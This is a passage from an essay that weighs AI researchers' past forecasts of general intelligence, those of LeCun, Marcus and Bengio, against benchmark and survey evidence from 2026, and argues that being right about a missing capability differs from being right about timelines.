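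The evidence from 2026 is very uneven. Models improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 after March, and OpenAI said that one of its models had settled a decades-old conjecture. This would probably have surprised all three men in 2018. Yet the leading models of 2025 did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2, and nobody has shown a robot with the practical sense of a ten-year-old.

Whether this is nearly general intelligence depends heavily on the definition. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together. The 69-year gap suggests that even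 experts' forecasts depend on how the question is asked.

The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before. The survey also predates reasoning models, so the researchers might give earlier dates now. But their answer was fairly close to the 2050 that Marcus gave Ford, so his date was not unusually pessimistic even after ChatGPT's release.

Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 and LeCun's longer timeline are both still possible. People who emphasize mathematics and programming tend to think general intelligence is close, because progress there has been fast and a program can check the answers. Those who emphasize the physical world, as LeCun does, see much less progress. A good forecast would have to estimate how soon success in mathematics and programming will help with the physical world, for example by letting AI systems do robotics research. Problems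 that look decades from being solved could then be solved much sooner. The participants in the 2017 and 2019 debates paid little attention to this possibility.

### Right about the ingredient, wrong about the distance

Someone can be right that AI lacks an ability that general intelligence requires and still badly underestimate what AI will be able to do. A machine without that ability may still write software, pass exams or prove theorems, unless those tasks require it too.

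Language models did not learn about the world by watching it, and they are still poor at judging physical events in video. LeCun could be right that this keeps them from human-level intelligence. But he was wrong to assume that it would also keep them from doing much that was impressive, because people had already written down a great deal of what others learn by observation.

Marcus's case is different because the systems may have acquired part of what he said was missing. He argued that answering the laundry question requires an internal model of the situation. Systems now answer such questions, so his forecast failed. If they do so with an internal model, he was wrong only in doubting that ordinary training could produce one. If they do so without one, he was wrong about what the question requires, and only that mistake would count against his theory of intelligence.

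Bengio was right that deliberate reasoning was missing, but adding it took less new machinery than he had expected, so the improvement came sooner.

A critic can defend almost any claim that AI lacks some ingredient by deciding, after each new success, that the task did not need it. Marcus avoided this in his bets by naming the tasks in advance. But four of the five tests he offered Musk need no body, and machines have to pass only three. Musk could therefore win the bet even if machines could not cook a meal, and LeCun could still be right about what they lack.
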